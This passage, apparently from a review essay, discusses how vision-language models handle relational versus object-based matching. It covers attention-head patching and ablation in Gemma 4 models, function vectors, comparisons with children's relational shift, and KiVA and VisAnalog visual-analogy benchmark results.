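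The researchers used activation patching to get causal evidence. They copied the activity of one attention head at a time in Gemma 4 26B between two prompts, one with the relational match as Image A and the other with it as Image B. Most heads had almost no effect. The head that most favoured the relational match was near the end of the network, and the one that most favoured the object match was near the middle. In five other models, the strongest relational head was always in the second half of the network.

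They conclude that an early process based on objects competes with a late one based on relations. They also switched off relational heads in Gemma 4 26B, with 60 trials per condition. When the model answered directly, switching off its top relational head lowered its relational choices from 100% to 87%, and switching off the top three lowered them to 50%. With written reasoning, it chose the relational match every time, whichever of these heads were off.

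The 50% score doesn't fit well with the idea that a relational process competes with an object-based one. If it did, removing the relational process should have pushed the score well below 50%, because the model would then have favored the object match. The three heads may instead mainly pass on the chosen letter. The relational match had a different letter in each of the two patched prompts, so a head that carried only "A" or "B" would also have shown a strong effect. That would also explain why written reasoning restores the score, because the model has already named the right picture in its own text and can copy the letter from there. Minegishi and colleagues conclude only that, with reasoning, the model can reach the relational answer without these heads.

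*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that is less open to this objection. The models are given a picture of several objects and have to name the one that is, for example, above a given object. In each of the two models tested, a few attention heads had a strong effect on the answers. The researchers averaged these heads' activity over many prompts to make a function vector for each relation, and adding this vector to prompts without examples improved accuracy. Because the vectors are averages, like Wessel's for ABA and ABB, they must carry something about the relation and not the answer to a particular prompt. One example by itself helped only a little. On artificial pictures, Qwen3-VL scored 20% with no example, 25% with one and 27% with four.

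Fu and colleagues looked for these heads only in the part of the model that handles language. *Relational Visual Similarity* (2025) gives some reason to think that language matters for such tasks. It compared image encoders with a model built on a vision-language model, all trained on the same captions, and the encoders captured relations between pictures less well. The paper attributes this to the knowledge that comes with language, but a vision-language model also differs from a plain image encoder in other ways.

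### Removing relational heads on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. In the ones Minegishi and colleagues used, the solver sees two to five pairs of grids, before and after a hidden change, and has to make the same change to a new grid. The researchers switched off the three strongest relational heads in Gemma 4 26B and 31B and tested the models on 66 and 80 puzzles respectively. They scored the share of correct cells because the smaller model got only about 23% of whole grids right even with no heads switched off.

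Both models lost more accuracy when the researchers switched off the relational heads than when they switched off three random heads. The relational heads must therefore do more than choose between two letters. But the random heads came from a pool that excluded the strongest relational and object heads, so they may have mattered less for any kind of answer. A control task without relations would have helped show whether the relational heads matter for relations in particular or for producing answers in general.

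### The shift in children

Young children often choose object matches, while older children and adults increasingly choose relational ones, a change psychologists call the relational shift. *Young children's learning of relational categories* connects this shift with word learning, since children learn names for kinds of objects before they learn words like "neighbor", which depend on how things relate to one another. Relations remain harder for some time. *Spatial Alignment Facilitates Visual Comparison in Children* found that six- and eight-year-olds did better when both the objects and the relation matched than when only the relation did.

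Some of the tests for children are also deliberately ambiguous. *Relational Reasoning Across Cultures* describes one in which pairs of blocks make music play and neither of the two choices is wrong. A child might conclude that a blue square causes the music and choose two blue squares, or that two different blocks cause it and choose a yellow circle with a red triangle.

Minegishi and colleagues call the rise with model size "developmental-like", but the resemblance to child development is suggestive at best. Gemma 4 E2B and Gemma 4 31B are separate networks, which a company may train differently, rather than one network at two stages of development. Following one network through its training would be a closer comparison. The smallest Qwen and InternVL models also lack the initial preference for objects that gives the shift in children its name. No children took this version of the test,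 so the human data come from experiments with other materials.

Age may not be the only influence on whether people attend to relations. *Relational Reasoning and Educational Applications* reports evidence that this attention could be a fairly stable difference between individuals, or a habit that training can change. A model, too, may prefer objects even though it can find relations. Haiku went from 43% to almost 100% when it reasoned in writing, which shows that it could find the relation all along.

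### Visual analogies with one example

Young children can use relations when no familiar objects distract them. *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) tested 42 children aged three to five on everyday objects. A child sees one object before and after a change, such as a rotation or the addition of a second copy. The child then sees a new object and picks which of three pictures shows the same change. All three pictures show the new object, so the child cannot choose an object match, and this time one answer is correct.

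The children did well, and adults were nearly perfect. GPT-o1, the best of the four models tested, did worse than the children on reflections and changes in number. Even when the researchers described the change in words, the models had trouble choosing the right picture for number, rotation and reflection. Two extra solved examples for each kind of change didn't help.

Later scores vary widely. On 700 KiVA problems in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right picture 87% of the time, GPT-4o 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 39%. Guessing would score 33%. Sonnet correctly described how the object had changed in 81% of the problems, about as often as Gemini, so its weakness was mostly in applying the change to a new object. Das and colleagues used these scores as a baseline for their own company's system, and they warn that the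 models may have trained on KiVA.

A much smaller network did better than any of them. It came second in the KiVA guest track of a 2025 computer-vision challenge, which Heyward, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Perception Test 2025*. *A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA-ICCV Challenge* (jsalvasoler, 2025) describes the network, which uses a pretrained vision transformer with 22.7 million weights. It turns the example pair into a list of numbers, does the same for the new object paired with each option, and picks the option whose list is most similar to the example's. It scored 100% on the standard problems and 95% on the hardest ones, where the new object also differs from the example in two other ways.

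The network had trained on 65,536 problems in each of 20 rounds, most of them newly generated with KiVA's own code. These problems used the same kinds of change as the test, so the network only had to recognise which familiar change the example showed. Its score is therefore weak evidence of whether it could learn a new kind of change from one example. The design also mattered, since having the transformer compare the two pictures of a pair directly had worked better than encoding them separately and subtracting the results.

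*VisAnalog* (Li, Chickering and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs instead of single objects. The model sees a photograph before and after an edit, such as a rotation or a change of colours, then sees a second photograph and answers a question about how it would look after the same edit. With one edit, GPT-o3 scored 77% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 71%. With four edits in a row, both scored about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. People scored 100% with one edit and 90% with four, but on only ten questions of each kind, and they knew the list of possible edits.

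Li and colleagues also gave two open models the exact edits to apply. With one edit, InternVL3.5 38B's score rose from 51% to 71%, and it would have reached about 80% if the model had been shown the edited photograph itself. With two edits, its score rose from 32% to 70%. So its main difficulty was working out the change from the example, whereas the KiVA models often failed even when they had the correct change. The two tests used different models and different kinds of pictures, and either difference could explain the contrast. Neither test included a model as recent as GPT-5.4.
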